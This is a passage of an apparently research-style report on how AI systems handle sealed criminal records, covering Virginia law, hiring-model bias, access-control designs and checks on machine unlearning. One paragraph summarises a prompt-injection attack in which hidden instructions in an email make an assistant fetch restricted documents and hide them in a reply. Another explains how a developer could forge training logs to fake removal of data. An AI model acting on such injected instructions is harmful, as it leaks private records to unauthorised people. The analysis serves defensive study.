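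Virginia, by contrast, restricts asking about sealed records but places few limits on using them in decisions, so a shop that learned of Reyes's larceny from a chatbot could refuse to hire her because of it. The Code of Virginia's *Prohibited practices by employers, educational institutions, agencies, etc* bars licensing bodies, landlords and insurers from rejecting someone solely for refusing to disclose a sealed record, but its clause on jobs lacks that protection.

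The clause may also cover fewer employers than it seems to. It applies to private employers "not subject to federal laws or regulations in the hiring process". Federal discrimination law covers almost every business with 15 or more employees, so a literal reading would exempt most of them. A court could read the phrase as exempting only employers that federal law requires to check records, but the section already has a separate exception for those.

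The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Virginia's Clean Slate Law Expands Requirements for Employers Performing Criminal Background Checks* (2026), assumes that the clause covers private employers generally. It advises them not to reject applicants over records they know are sealed, and describes employers in California and New York as "similarly prohibited" from considering such records. The advice is prudent, but the Virginia text contains no such prohibition. The firm notes that the section gives applicants no right to sue.

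### Deliberate use or any influence

Legislators wrote these bans for people who read a record and react to it. Of the bans' wordings, Illinois's "considered" best fits a human reader. A manager can consider a conviction, but it is less natural to say that a model did so when its weights made a low score slightly more probable.

California's wording is broader. "As a factor" covers a conviction that only contributed to the decision. The penalties also imply that an employer can break the rule without meaning to, because they are higher for intentional violations. An applicant can claim actual damages or $200, whichever is greater. This rises to three times the actual damages or $500 if the violation was intentional.

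Indiana's ban uses the words "because of". In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court interpreted the same words in federal employment law as a test of whether the outcome would have been different without the protected trait. If Indiana's courts follow that reading, the ban covers any influence of the record large enough to change the result, even if no one at the company knew of it.

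It can also be unclear what counts as a "record." The Illinois General Assembly's *Arrest record* bars employers from using an arrest record against an applicant but lets them use "other information" indicating that the person did what they were arrested for. This exception concerns arrests, so it would not apply to a conviction like Reyes's, but a company might use similar reasoning to defend a tool that learned of a theft from a neighbour's blog post rather than a court file.

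The Illinois State Bar Association says that an employer who finds a cleared record online and uses it risks liability, though such a case can be hard to win. In the experience it describes, applicants have often got the job after all by showing the employer the court's order. Applicants can do this only if they find out that the record counted against them, which a low score doesn't reveal.

### How a conviction can change a score

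Suppose the shop's tool asks a language model to rate each application from 0 to 100. Reyes's name is part of the input, and everything in the input affects the probability of each score. If training on the 12 documents tied her name to larceny, that association could make low scores more likely, even in a model that refuses to discuss anyone's criminal history.

Nobody seems to have measured this effect for criminal records. A name alone would probably not bring up a conviction that appeared only 12 times in the training data. But the *Hubble* models supplied planted personal details far more accurately when the prompt contained most of the person's other details. A job application lists such details as her town, her age, and where and when she worked.

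A tool with web access can also look applicants up. If it finds the newspaper's round-up, the offence enters the model's input, where it is likely to affect the score more than a conviction the model faintly memorised in training. Removing the documents from training addresses only the memorised conviction, so keeping the page out of the decision also requires blocking the search.

Neither retraining nor non-use helps when other traits stand in for the record. A model may have learned from millions of documents that a long gap in employment sometimes means prison, or that arrests are more common in some neighbourhoods and among Black Americans. It can then mark down an applicant for a gap or a certain address without any information about that person's past. A model retrained without Reyes's documents would do the same. The formal version of non-use compares decisions with and without the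 conviction while the rest of the application stays fixed, so a tool that ignores the conviction but penalises the gap would still pass.

Discrimination law covers some of these proxies. Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment* explains that an Illinois amendment in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, or using zip codes as a proxy for protected traits. California's rules define a proxy as a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected one, according to Mondaq's *California's New AI and Automated Decision Rules*. These rules are about traits such as race, gender and disability, so an address that stood in for a sealed conviction would fall under them only if it also stood in for one of those traits.

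According to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), a puzzle game that elicits information about a disability may count as an unlawful medical inquiry. By analogy, a regulator could reason that using a tool built to guess at sealed convictions counts as asking about them.

### What employers did without the question

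"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal history on the application form, though usually not from checking later. To test how employers respond, Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. They randomly assigned each applicant's race and criminal history and counted callbacks.

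Employers who asked about criminal records called back white applicants slightly more often than otherwise identical Black applicants. The University of Michigan's *'ban the box' laws may increase employment discrimination* reports that this gap became more than four times larger after employers stopped asking. In the published paper, white applicants' lead in callbacks grew from 7 to 43 per cent.

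Suppose 10 per cent of applicants in one group and 30 per cent in another have a criminal record, and an employer wants to avoid hiring anyone who has one. If the application form asks about records, the employer can reject those who disclose one and treat everyone else alike. Without the question, an employer who guesses from group averages treats each member of the second group as having a 30 per cent chance of a record. The 70 per cent of that group who have no record are then worse off than when the form asked. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) makes the same point about hiding information in general, and warns that suppressing criminal records can push decision-makers towards using race.

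The Washington Examiner's *Study* describes two other papers, which disagree about ban-the-box policies. Shoag and Veuger concluded that the policies help low-skilled Black workers and probably harm women, who are less likely to have a conviction. Doleac found that Black and Hispanic men without college degrees were significantly less likely to have a job after the laws than before. The methods also differ. Agan and Starr's experiment isolates the employer's first response but cannot show who would have been hired, while employment figures measure actual jobs but also reflect everything else that changed in those years.

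*Ban The Box?* (2022) uses a theoretical model to argue that these laws may change little in markets where many applicants have short work histories. It notes that people with a felony conviction tend to get their first one before they are 25.

This does not justify leaving cleared records visible. In a research brief, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, Agan and Starr call the policy counterproductive for reducing racial disparity when used alone. They suggest pairing it with stronger enforcement of discrimination law or larger tax credits for hiring people with records. A company that removes convictions from its hiring model should expect a similar side effect and look for it, because the model can still use the applicant's name, address and work history.

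### Experiments on models that screen applicants

This research has hardly covered criminal records. *AgentCIScope* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect privacy norms, includes a related scenario in which a recruiting assistant holds a note about an applicant's 2017 misdemeanour. The assistant receives a request to send an engineering manager a complete update in the source's own wording, although the manager may see only the applicant's qualifications and hiring status. The scenario tests whether the assistant leaks the note, but an assistant that withheld it could still rank the applicant lower because of it.

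Audits of other traits show that such effects are unstable. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a 2025 experiment in which leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 24,024 pairs of applications on each of 14 models, released over three years, and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) tested 29 models, which on the whole favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. These patterns were weak at first and grew stronger after alignment training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A hiring tool that passes a test this year could therefore fail it once the seller switches to a newer model.

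The closest result to Reyes's situation comes from *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025), which tested models on otherwise identical candidates for jobs such as cashier and software developer. The models favored candidates who said they had no disability over both those who disclosed one and those who chose not to say. If models treat silence about convictions the same way, Reyes would do better to answer "no", as Virginia allows, than to leave the box blank.

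Models also pick up characteristics that nobody states. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models rated writers of African American English lower on personal traits based on the text of their tweets alone. Telling the models the dialect often made the bias worse. Deleting a name or tick-box from an application would still leave such cues in the covering letter.

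The harm grows when many employers buy the same tool. Stanford University (2026) reports that, with hiring AI in actual use, some people who applied for 10 positions through a games-based assessment got a "do not recommend" for every one. This happened more often than it would have if the companies had decided independently. A manager who remembers an old newspaper story can keep Reyes from getting one job, but a shared model that memorised it could lower her score everywhere she applies.

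### A test on Reyes's application

A tester can look for a silent influence by changing one thing in an application at a time and running it through the tool repeatedly. Three versions of Reyes's file are enough to start with:

- the file as she would submit it, with her name and no mention of a conviction
- the same file under an invented name
- the file under the invented name, with a 2016 petit larceny conviction stated

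The difference between the tool's results on the first two files measures whatever it associates with Reyes's name. The third file shows whether the tool reacts to a conviction. If it doesn't, a memorised conviction is unlikely to affect its decisions. Putting the conviction under an invented name also keeps her sealed record out of the seller's logs.

The number of runs depends on the smallest difference worth finding. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which the tool recommends an interview for two versions. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each version needs about

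7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. To detect a fall from 60 to 55 per cent, that is about 1,530. Smaller gaps can matter too: in a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications, which *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites, distinctively Black names lowered the rate at which employers made contact by 2.1 percentage points. Finding a gap of that size here would take about 8,600 runs of each version. Software can do this cheaply, but if the tool gives the same answer every time, repetition adds nothing and the tester has to compare the underlying scores or vary the job advert.

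Testing one invented name is not enough, even over many runs, because names suggest ethnicity, age and class, and the tool may favour one over another for reasons unrelated to larceny. A better test uses 99 invented names that suggest the same background as "Dana Reyes". Suppose the tool recommends an interview for those names between 55 and 65 per cent of the time, with an average of 60, and for Reyes 52 per cent of the time. If nothing set her name apart, it would have a one in 100 chance of coming last. When the conviction is stated, the average for the invented names falls to 35 per cent, which shows that the tool penalises convictions.

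The tester can then repeat the runs with web search turned off. If Reyes's rate returns to normal, the tool was reading a page about her. If it stays at 52 per cent, the cause is probably in the weights, though it could be something other than the record that the model learned about her, or something it learned about another Dana Reyes.

Even a clear test result might not win her a case. With these figures, the tool rejects her 48 per cent of the time with the conviction and 40 per cent without it. Assuming that the conviction never helps her, it accounts for 8 of every 48 rejections, or one in six. Under a "because of" rule, she would normally have to show that the conviction more likely than not changed the outcome, and one in six is well below half. California's "as a factor" wording suits this evidence better, because the test shows that the conviction counts against her in every application,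 even though it changes the outcome of only some.

A tool can pass the test because it ignores most of what applicants write, including the conviction. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) guards against this in an audit of four models with 210 CVs, some of which differ in qualifications that ought to matter. Fifteen experts checked the intended ranking of those qualifications. A tester could add a version of Reyes's file with an extra year of relevant experience and check that the score goes up.

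Asking a tool for its reasons is not a reliable way to check whether an expunged record influenced its decision. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) audits models that assess mortgage applications. Each file includes the minority share of the neighbourhood's population, and a model that denies the loan must choose from reason codes such as credit history, collateral or "other". No code names the neighbourhood's makeup, so if that figure influenced a denial, the stated reasons would not show it.

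The test on Reyes's file also cannot detect any use of a proxy, because every version of the file has the same address and work history. The tester could fill an employment gap and see whether the score rises. But an employer may lawfully prefer more experience, so a rise would not prove that the tool had treated the gap as a sign of prison.

The easiest way to keep the conviction itself out of the decision requires no unlearning. The employer can replace the applicant's name with a number before the model receives the file, and turn off the model's web search. The model then has much less to connect the file with what it learned about Reyes, although a capable one might still recognise her from her town, her past employers and a summer at a particular charity. Proxies for a conviction, such as gaps and addresses, are much harder to remove. To measure how closely they track sealed convictions,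 the tool's seller would need to know which past applicants had one, and Virginia designed its notice rules to stop companies from keeping that information.

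## Giving access to authorised users only

Some people and agencies have a legal right to see a sealed conviction, so the state cannot simply erase it. The Code of Virginia (*Sealing of criminal history record information*) requires the Criminal Justice Services Board to adopt procedures for sealing records promptly and for opening them when the law allows. An AI system that answers questions about these records has to do both.

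### Who may still see a sealed record

The Code of Virginia lists 28 purposes for which agencies may release or use a sealed record. The table sorts them into eight rough groups.

| Group | Purposes | Who may use the record, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 1 | Officials who check whether someone may buy or own a gun |
| Public safety and court jobs | 5 | Police forces, ambulance services, the state forensic laboratory and courts, to screen applicants |
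| Other jobs | 5 | Employers that federal, state or local law requires to ask; employers of commercial drivers; posts with national security rules |
| Court cases | 5 | Judges, prosecutors, defendants and other parties, for bail, sentencing and evidence; fingerprint and DNA matching |
| Families | 3 | Parties to child custody and protective order cases; social services |
| Research and audit | 2 | Three state research bodies and the state auditor |
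| Administration | 6 | Collecting fines, choosing jurors, publishing court opinions, providing behavioural health services, checking that a sealing was lawful, helping screening companies comply |
| The person concerned | 1 | Reyes, for any reason |

Many of these purposes exist because some effects of a conviction outlast the sealing. Under the Code of Virginia, sealing does not restore a person's gun rights or cancel an unpaid fine. A court deciding who should care for a child may consider Reyes's larceny and require her to disclose it. If police arrested her again, the judge would have to consider the larceny at the bail hearing and at any sentencing.

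Permission depends on the purpose as well as the person. Under the Virginia Administrative Code, a police employee who has routine access to a record and uses it for a purpose outside that routine counts as disseminating it, and the use is unauthorised unless the employee goes through the normal request procedure. A deputy who screens Reyes for a job at the sheriff's office may read her record, but he may not use it to decide whether to rent her a flat he owns.

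Permission also depends on which copy someone wants. The State Police may release their entry for any of the 28 purposes. To see the paper or scanned court file, a person needs a court order, which a judge may issue only for one of those purposes. The courts' electronic case system is open to just four kinds of user: the research bodies, the auditor, people who collect fines, and people who bill the courts for work on criminal cases.

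### When a sealing turns out to be a mistake

Automatic sealing relies on database searches, which can miss records. Suppose a Maryland court had convicted Reyes of shoplifting in 2019 and Virginia's search missed the conviction. She would not have had seven years without a conviction, so the September 2026 order would be contrary to law. Under the Code of Virginia, a court could void the sealing on a motion made by September 2028, two years after the order. A court can also void a sealing obtained by petition if the procedure was not strictly followed. Prosecutors need the sealed record to argue that a sealing should be voided, and one of the 28 purposes lets them see it.

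If the court granted the motion, the conviction would become public again. An official can restore it in a database by changing one field, but a screening company that had removed it from a model's weights would have to train the model on it again. The company might not learn that the court had voided the order, because the chapter sets out no procedure for notifying screening companies.

A system that serves both landlords and sentencing courts must therefore withhold a fact from landlords while supplying it to courts, and be able to reverse its treatment of that fact later. Designers can enforce this limit on access through ordinary software around the model, the model's structure, or its training.

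### A store that checks each request

The simplest design keeps criminal records out of the weights and in a database, where each entry has a status of "public" or "sealed". It handles a question in four steps:

1. The user logs in and states a purpose.
2. Ordinary software, not the language model, looks up which records this user may see for this purpose.
3. The software searches only those records and adds any match to the model's input.
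4. The model writes its answer from that input.

The order of the second and third steps matters. If the software searched everything and then dropped the forbidden results, a landlord who usually gets five results might get four and wonder what the fifth was.

Suppose three people ask this system what convictions Dana Reyes has, and each gives her date of birth. The first, the property manager, selects "rental application". Renting is not a permitted purpose, so the software searches only public records and finds nothing. The model replies that it found no public record, exactly as it would for someone who had never been in court.

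The second is a State Police employee checking a gun purchase. The employee enters the transaction number, and the software confirms that the check is open before it searches sealed records. The search returns the larceny conviction, and the employee decides whether it bars the sale, which a single petit larceny conviction normally does not. The gun dealer needs only that decision, so the system should not disclose the conviction to the dealer.

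The third authorised user is Reyes herself. Under the Virginia Administrative Code, police agencies can ask people who request their own record for two identity documents, one with a photograph. An online system would need a check at least as strong. After passing it, she gets the full entry, marked as sealed. Her access creates a weakness, because the property manager could ask her to log in and show him the screen. The Code of Virginia forbids him to require this in a rental application, but the software cannot detect it if he does.

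In this design, a cleverly worded question cannot extract the record from the model, because the model never receives the record unless the user is authorised to see it. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a Microsoft paper, that only such permission checks reliably prevent leaks. Output filters and differentially private training only make leaks less likely.

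They also show how a store can fail when more than one person receives the answer. In their example, Alice uses an assistant to draft a reply to an email from Bob. Hidden instructions in Bob's email cause the assistant to retrieve documents that only Alice may see and conceal their contents in the reply. The attack can work even if people review both messages.

A sealed criminal record could leak without anyone hiding anything. If the property manager emailed a probation officer about Reyes, the officer's software assistant could retrieve her sealed conviction, because the officer is allowed to see it, and mention it in the draft reply. Bhatt and colleagues propose that the software retrieve only information that every recipient is allowed to see.

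A user can also lie about the purpose. Transaction and case numbers make this harder, but many employers have no such number. The store protects only its own copy of the record, not what the model learned in training or can find on the web.

### Parts of a model that can be switched off

Other designs let a model learn restricted information but confine it to a separate part of the weights. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router chooses which experts process each token. Each data owner starts from a public model, freezes it, and trains one new expert alongside it on private data. The developer then combines the experts. Because no other part of the model learned from an owner's data, switching off that owner's expert removes the data's influence completely.

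The combined model had 37 billion weights and seven added experts for subjects such as news, mathematics and code. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Switching off the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

Users who have an expert switched on may be able to extract its training data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and had it continue each one ten times. It reproduced 0.7 per cent of the documents almost exactly, while a model that had never trained on the mathematics data reproduced 0.1 per cent. For private or sensitive data, they advise training the expert with differential privacy.

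For Reyes, the bigger problem is sorting the documents. *FlexOlmo* used a classifier to separate news articles from the rest of the web text. That classifier might catch the newspaper's round-up and its four copies, but the other seven documents about her, such as the mugshot pages and the people-search listings, would probably stay in the public part, which is always on. Turning experts on or off is also too coarse a control, because a sentencing court that turned on an expert for sealed records would get access to everyone's sealed records, not just hers.

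Adapters apply the same idea with less computation. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on one collection of data and attaches to a larger model. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) built three access-control methods on techniques of this kind and proposed "access advantage", a measure of how well such a system enforces its limits. They tested the methods on five public datasets, including news reports and questions about medical research. Each dataset covers a whole subject, whereas sealing concerns one person at a time. A developer could train an adapter for each sealed conviction, but storing the same information in a database table would take almost no computation.

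Bhatt and colleagues would let a person use a model that a company has trained further on restricted documents only if that person may read every one of those documents. The company therefore has to find a group of documents and a group of users such that every user has access to every document. Finding the largest such combination is computationally very hard, so Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, which applies the rule, uses a shortcut based on existing access lists. Under this rule, hardly anyone could use a model trained on all of Virginia's sealed convictions. Reyes may see only her own, and a police force may see only those of its applicants. The state's research bodies are the most likely exception.

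### Steering what a model learns into chosen weights

*FlexOlmo* trains its experts separately. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to separate information within a single training run, by controlling which weights each piece of training data can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved on it. They set aside a small share of the weights for restricted material and divide the training text into three groups:

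- Text labelled restricted changes only the set-aside weights.
- Text labelled safe passes through the model with those weights set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
- Text without a clear label can change any of the weights.

After training, the restricted weights are set to zero. A developer that wanted access control instead of permanent removal could keep a copy of them and load it for authorised users.

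They tested this on a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the restricted subject. Training on the other subjects took about 6 per cent more computation. The separation was also hard to reverse. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after RMU, an editing method that scrambles a model's activations. A model trained on data with biology and three neighbouring subjects filtered out also needed 92 million.

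The method tolerates some labelling mistakes, because unlabelled restricted text still mainly changes the restricted weights. That could help with the blog post about "Dana R." But the experiments separated biology from other subjects and Spanish from English, and two Spanish stories resemble each other much more than a blogger's remark about a neighbour resembles a court report. The models were also tiny by current standards, although less information leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

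*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the approach to mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. Restricted text updates only some designated experts. The method also trains the original experts on general text with the designated ones switched off, which is supposed to make the restricted knowledge in the original experts decay. This avoids retraining from scratch, but the method freezes the rest of the model, including the attention layers, so anything those parts hold about Reyes would remain.

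### A model that answers only with a credential

A developer can also leave the restricted information in the model and train the model to reveal it only to users with a password. In *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the password is a string of ten random tokens that authorised users put in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation. Training rewards the model for answering fully when the password is present and for refusing when it is absent.

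Liu and colleagues tested this on medical questions and on *TOFU*'s invented authors, where the model had to protect the details of 20 of the 200. With Llama 3 as the base model, accuracy was 99.8 per cent on the medical test and 94.75 per cent on *TOFU*.

These averages hide the errors that matter most for a sealed record. In the test on authors, the model was supposed to answer about 4,000 of the 4,400 questions and refuse the other 400. The published rates imply that Llama 3 answered about 43 of those 400, or 11 per cent, while the larger Llama 2 model answered about 5 and the smaller one about 69. On medical questions, Llama 3's failure rate was only about half a per cent, which suggests that models learn to refuse questions on a whole subject more reliably than questions about particular people. But in another test, with wrong keys, all three models refused every restricted question.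 The two results are hard to reconcile unless a wrong key itself prompts a refusal.

Nobody is likely to guess ten random tokens, but an authorised user could leak them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and acknowledge that their method has one fixed key and only two levels of access. A deputy with the key could open every sealed record for any purpose. Changing the key, or making a conviction public again after a court voids the sealing, would require training the model further. The model's refusals could also reveal that Reyes has a sealed record.

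More recent methods try to represent users' permissions in more detail. Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, in *sudoLLM*, replace the fixed key with subtle changes to each query that depend on who the user is. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains a model to reason about the user's permissions before it answers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a method that needs no extra training. They found that the same question produces distinct activation patterns under different permissions, and they push the activations towards the pattern that matches the user's permissions.

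All of these methods still rely on the model to behave as intended. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) points out that a language model has no built-in way to identify who is asking, and that it can answer the same question differently depending on its phrasing. A trained model is therefore a poor choice for controlling access to sealed records when ordinary software can do the job, though it could serve as a second check.

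### What access logs prove and what they expose

The Virginia Administrative Code requires police agencies to log every request for a criminal history and keep each entry for at least two years. Each entry lists the date, the agency and person who asked, the official who answered, and either the subject's name and identification number or a note that the search found no record. If an agency later corrects a record, it uses the log to notify everyone who received the wrong version in the previous two years.

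If someone leaks Reyes's conviction, the log can show which officials had recently asked for it. But it can't show what they did with it, or rule out that the leak came from a newspaper or a model's weights. The log also isn't required to record the purpose of a release, even though whether the release was lawful depends on its purpose. An auditor could see that a deputy requested Reyes's record in October but not whether it was for a job application or a flat. A store for AI queries should therefore log the stated purpose and the transaction or case number that supports it.

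The log is also sensitive. It shows which people have a record, and the name of the agency that asked can suggest that someone applied for a police job or is in a custody dispute. A chatbot's log could be worse, because it may hold the full text of the answers, which would make it a second, unsealed copy of every conviction the system has supplied. The operator should log the record's number instead of its contents. For the property manager's query, the entry should read "no public record found" rather than "refused, sealed", or the log would become another list of sealed cases.

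Keeping logs for a shorter time reduces this exposure but makes mistakes harder to correct. Draft amendments from the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services would cut the minimum retention period from two years to one. The State Police would then have to notify only those who had obtained a record within the year before its sealing. A court can void a sealing up to two years after it takes effect, and by then an agency might have deleted the entries showing whom it had told that no record existed.

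## What can be verified, and by whom

Suppose a screening company writes to tell Reyes that it has removed her conviction from its model. She can check this only by asking the model about herself. If the attorney general sued, a court could order the company to let an expert examine the weights, the training files and the logs. Reyes mainly wants to know whether a landlord could still get the conviction out of the model. A court applying a ban on keeping records, such as Texas's, might have to decide whether the conviction is still in the weights.

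### Why the weights cannot prove removal

Testing the weights can show that removal failed, for example if the model correctly completes "Dana Reyes, 24, of Roanoke, guilty of" and doesn't give the same answer for similar people. But no inspection of the weights can prove that removal succeeded, because training can arrive at the same weights with or without a given example, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021).

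This is possible because each training step adjusts the weights by the average of the changes computed from a batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average. A developer that wants to keep its model unchanged can go through its training log and replace each batch containing Reyes's documents with one that doesn't contain them but would have moved the weights in nearly the same way. It can then present the altered log as proof that it never used the documents. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tried it on a small model that recognises handwritten digits, drawing random batches of 1,000 images and keeping the one that came closest to reproducing the original step. The resulting weights were about 0.000001 away from the real ones. An inspector who repeated the steps would have to tolerate small differences between computers, and could easily miss a gap of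 that size.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) finds that a randomly chosen example will almost never work as a forgery unless someone engineers the data for that purpose. An honest developer is therefore very unlikely to produce a forged log by accident, but an audit also has to catch dishonest developers. Forging a log may well be harder for a large language model than for a model that reads digits.

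Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can make checkable claims only about its procedure. In its letter to Reyes, the company should therefore say which files it trained the model on and how, not that the model has forgotten her.

### Evidence about the process

The easiest evidence to produce is a data manifest, a list of every training file with a hash of its contents. If the developer publishes one hash of the whole list before training, it cannot swap files later without anyone noticing. An auditor can search the listed files for Reyes's name, but the search will miss files that use only "Dana R." The manifest also doesn't prove that the developer trained on those files and no others.

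A training log records the weights at intervals and the batches used in between, so an auditor can repeat a few stretches of training and compare the results. To make the log harder to forge, the auditor could choose the random order of the batches after the developer has fixed the list of files. Open developers already keep records good enough for this kind of check. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reconstructed the exact order of the data in a 50-billion-token stage of training OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and reran that stage with some documents replaced.

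Commercial developers are unlikely to show an auditor all their data and weights, but a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets them prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that the weights were trained on that data. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the data or weights, such as the number of training documents that contain the words "Dana Reyes".

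Such proofs are still far too slow for training a large language model. The table combines two sets of performance figures. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compiled the first in *zkLLMPoT*, and Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the second in *zkLoRA* for LoRA, a common way to train an adapter.

| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
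| Confidential-DPproof | Differentially private training | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZkAudit | Training | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per step |
| Kaizen | Training | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step |
| zkLoRA | Fine-tuning with LoRA | 13 billion | 249 seconds per example, plus 554 for commitments |
| zkLLMPoT | The model's score on chosen text | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

VaultGemma's training covered about 52 billion sequences on 2,048 chips. By a rough calculation, the same number of chips would need almost a century to prove that training run at 122 seconds per sequence, the fastest time in the *zkLoRA* tests. *ZK-APEX* (2025) also calls proofs of full retraining impractical. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts proofs of training so that a mask leaves out chosen examples, and adds defences against forging. Because it builds on these proofs, the computation required is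 likely to remain an obstacle for large models.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by not proving the training. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what probability the model assigns to it. The developer must commit first because, if it knew the text in advance, it could adjust the model to pass. Their times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, so a complete proof could take longer. A proof of this kind could show that the model assigns a low probability to the newspaper's line about Reyes, but not that the developer removed the line from the training text.

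### Testing for a document in the training data

An auditor without access to the developer's files has to work from the model's behaviour. Membership inference tests whether a text was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model assigns the text a higher probability than it would have without training on it. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training document above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

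These tests are weak on large language models. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, ran 18 of them on open models with up to 32 billion weights, and the best averaged an AUC of 0.68. When the seen and unseen texts also differed in other ways, such as their wording, some AUCs shifted by up to 0.42. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 comparison models to run one of the most powerful known tests, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. They also found no correlation between how easily the test identified a text and how easily they could extract it, so an auditor can't use identification as a substitute for extraction, or extraction for identification.

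Banaei and colleagues measured how well a tester with almost ideal information could detect whether a model had been trained on a document. They matched documents in pairs, randomly chose one from each pair to train on, and compared the result with a twin model whose training was otherwise the same. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unseen documents, the test detected only 3.8 per cent of the documents that the model had processed once. It detected 79 per cent of documents inserted eight times, though that figure rests on about 100 pairs.

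A positive result is more trustworthy when training documents make up a larger share of those tested. If one in 500 of the tested documents had been in the training data eight times, only 13 per cent of the flagged documents would actually be training documents. That figure would rise to 81 per cent if one in 20 had been. Reyes's 12 documents would make her easier to detect than someone with a single mention, but she has no otherwise identical model trained without them for comparison.

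Training on a group of documents is much easier to detect than training on a single one. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting training at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A regulator could therefore check more reliably whether a developer had removed a whole month's sealed cases than whether it had removed Reyes. For comparison, the regulator would need similar court reports that the model had never processed, because training on some documents also makes others of the same kind more probable. For scientific papers, this side effect was larger than the effect of including the paper itself. When the only comparison available was an earlier public version of the model, detection required 87 pairs instead of 13.

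Tests like these can disprove a mathematical guarantee but cannot establish one, because a better test might find what they missed. If a test flags 79 per cent of the documents that were in the training data and 1 per cent of those that weren't, then, leaving δ aside, ε must be at least the natural logarithm of 79, or about 4.4. A developer that claimed an ε of 2 for those documents would be wrong.

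### Scores that overstate forgetting

Many unlearning papers treat a membership score near chance as proof that a model has forgotten an example. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues found that the usual tests overstate privacy because they apply one rule to every example (*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, 2024). Some sentences are easy to predict whether or not a model has trained on them, so a single threshold misjudges many of them. Their stronger test uses a separate rule for each example. It trains some models on the example and then unlearns it, trains others without it, and fits a rule that separates the two groups.

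On an image classifier, the usual test was right less than 55 per cent of the time after the two best unlearning methods, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The stronger test beat guessing by two to three times that margin. The researchers then fine-tuned a language model on 100 invented personal details, such as a named woman's salary, and tried two methods of unlearning them. The stronger test was still right at least 80 per cent of the time. In the image experiment, unlearning made some examples easier to identify, so a good average could hide a complete failure for Reyes.

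A score near 0.5 can also come from a bad comparison. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) retrained small fine-tuned models without certain records, so the fine-tuning had left nothing to forget. A sound test should have given scores of about 0.5, but the averages ranged from 0.122 to 0.474. In one case, the comparison texts came from a different group than the deleted records, and replacing them with texts from the same pool raised the score from 0.257 to 0.523.

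Gulati and Wunder first check the test on a retrained model. They then require an edited model to meet three conditions at once: a membership score near chance, predictions that have shifted mainly on the deleted records, and intact general performance. They tried three editing methods, and no version of any of them passed. Some badly damaged models would have passed on the membership score alone.

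Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, examine how a company could show a person that it has deleted her data, by demonstrating that the original and edited models' predictions differ on her data but not on other people's. None of eleven unlearning methods did this well while also forgetting the data, keeping the model's other abilities and hiding the deletion from outsiders. They propose training the edited model to make the difference larger, then drafting every answer with the original model and discarding drafts to which the edited model assigns a much lower probability. This report classes that method as suppression, because a company using it could show Reyes impressive evidence of deletion while still running the weights that contain her conviction.

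People can also plant marked examples in their own data and check later whether the model still reacts to the mark. *ZK-APEX* notes that a dishonest provider can evade such tests. Reyes couldn't use them, because other people wrote all 12 documents about her.

### What 3,000 questions can show

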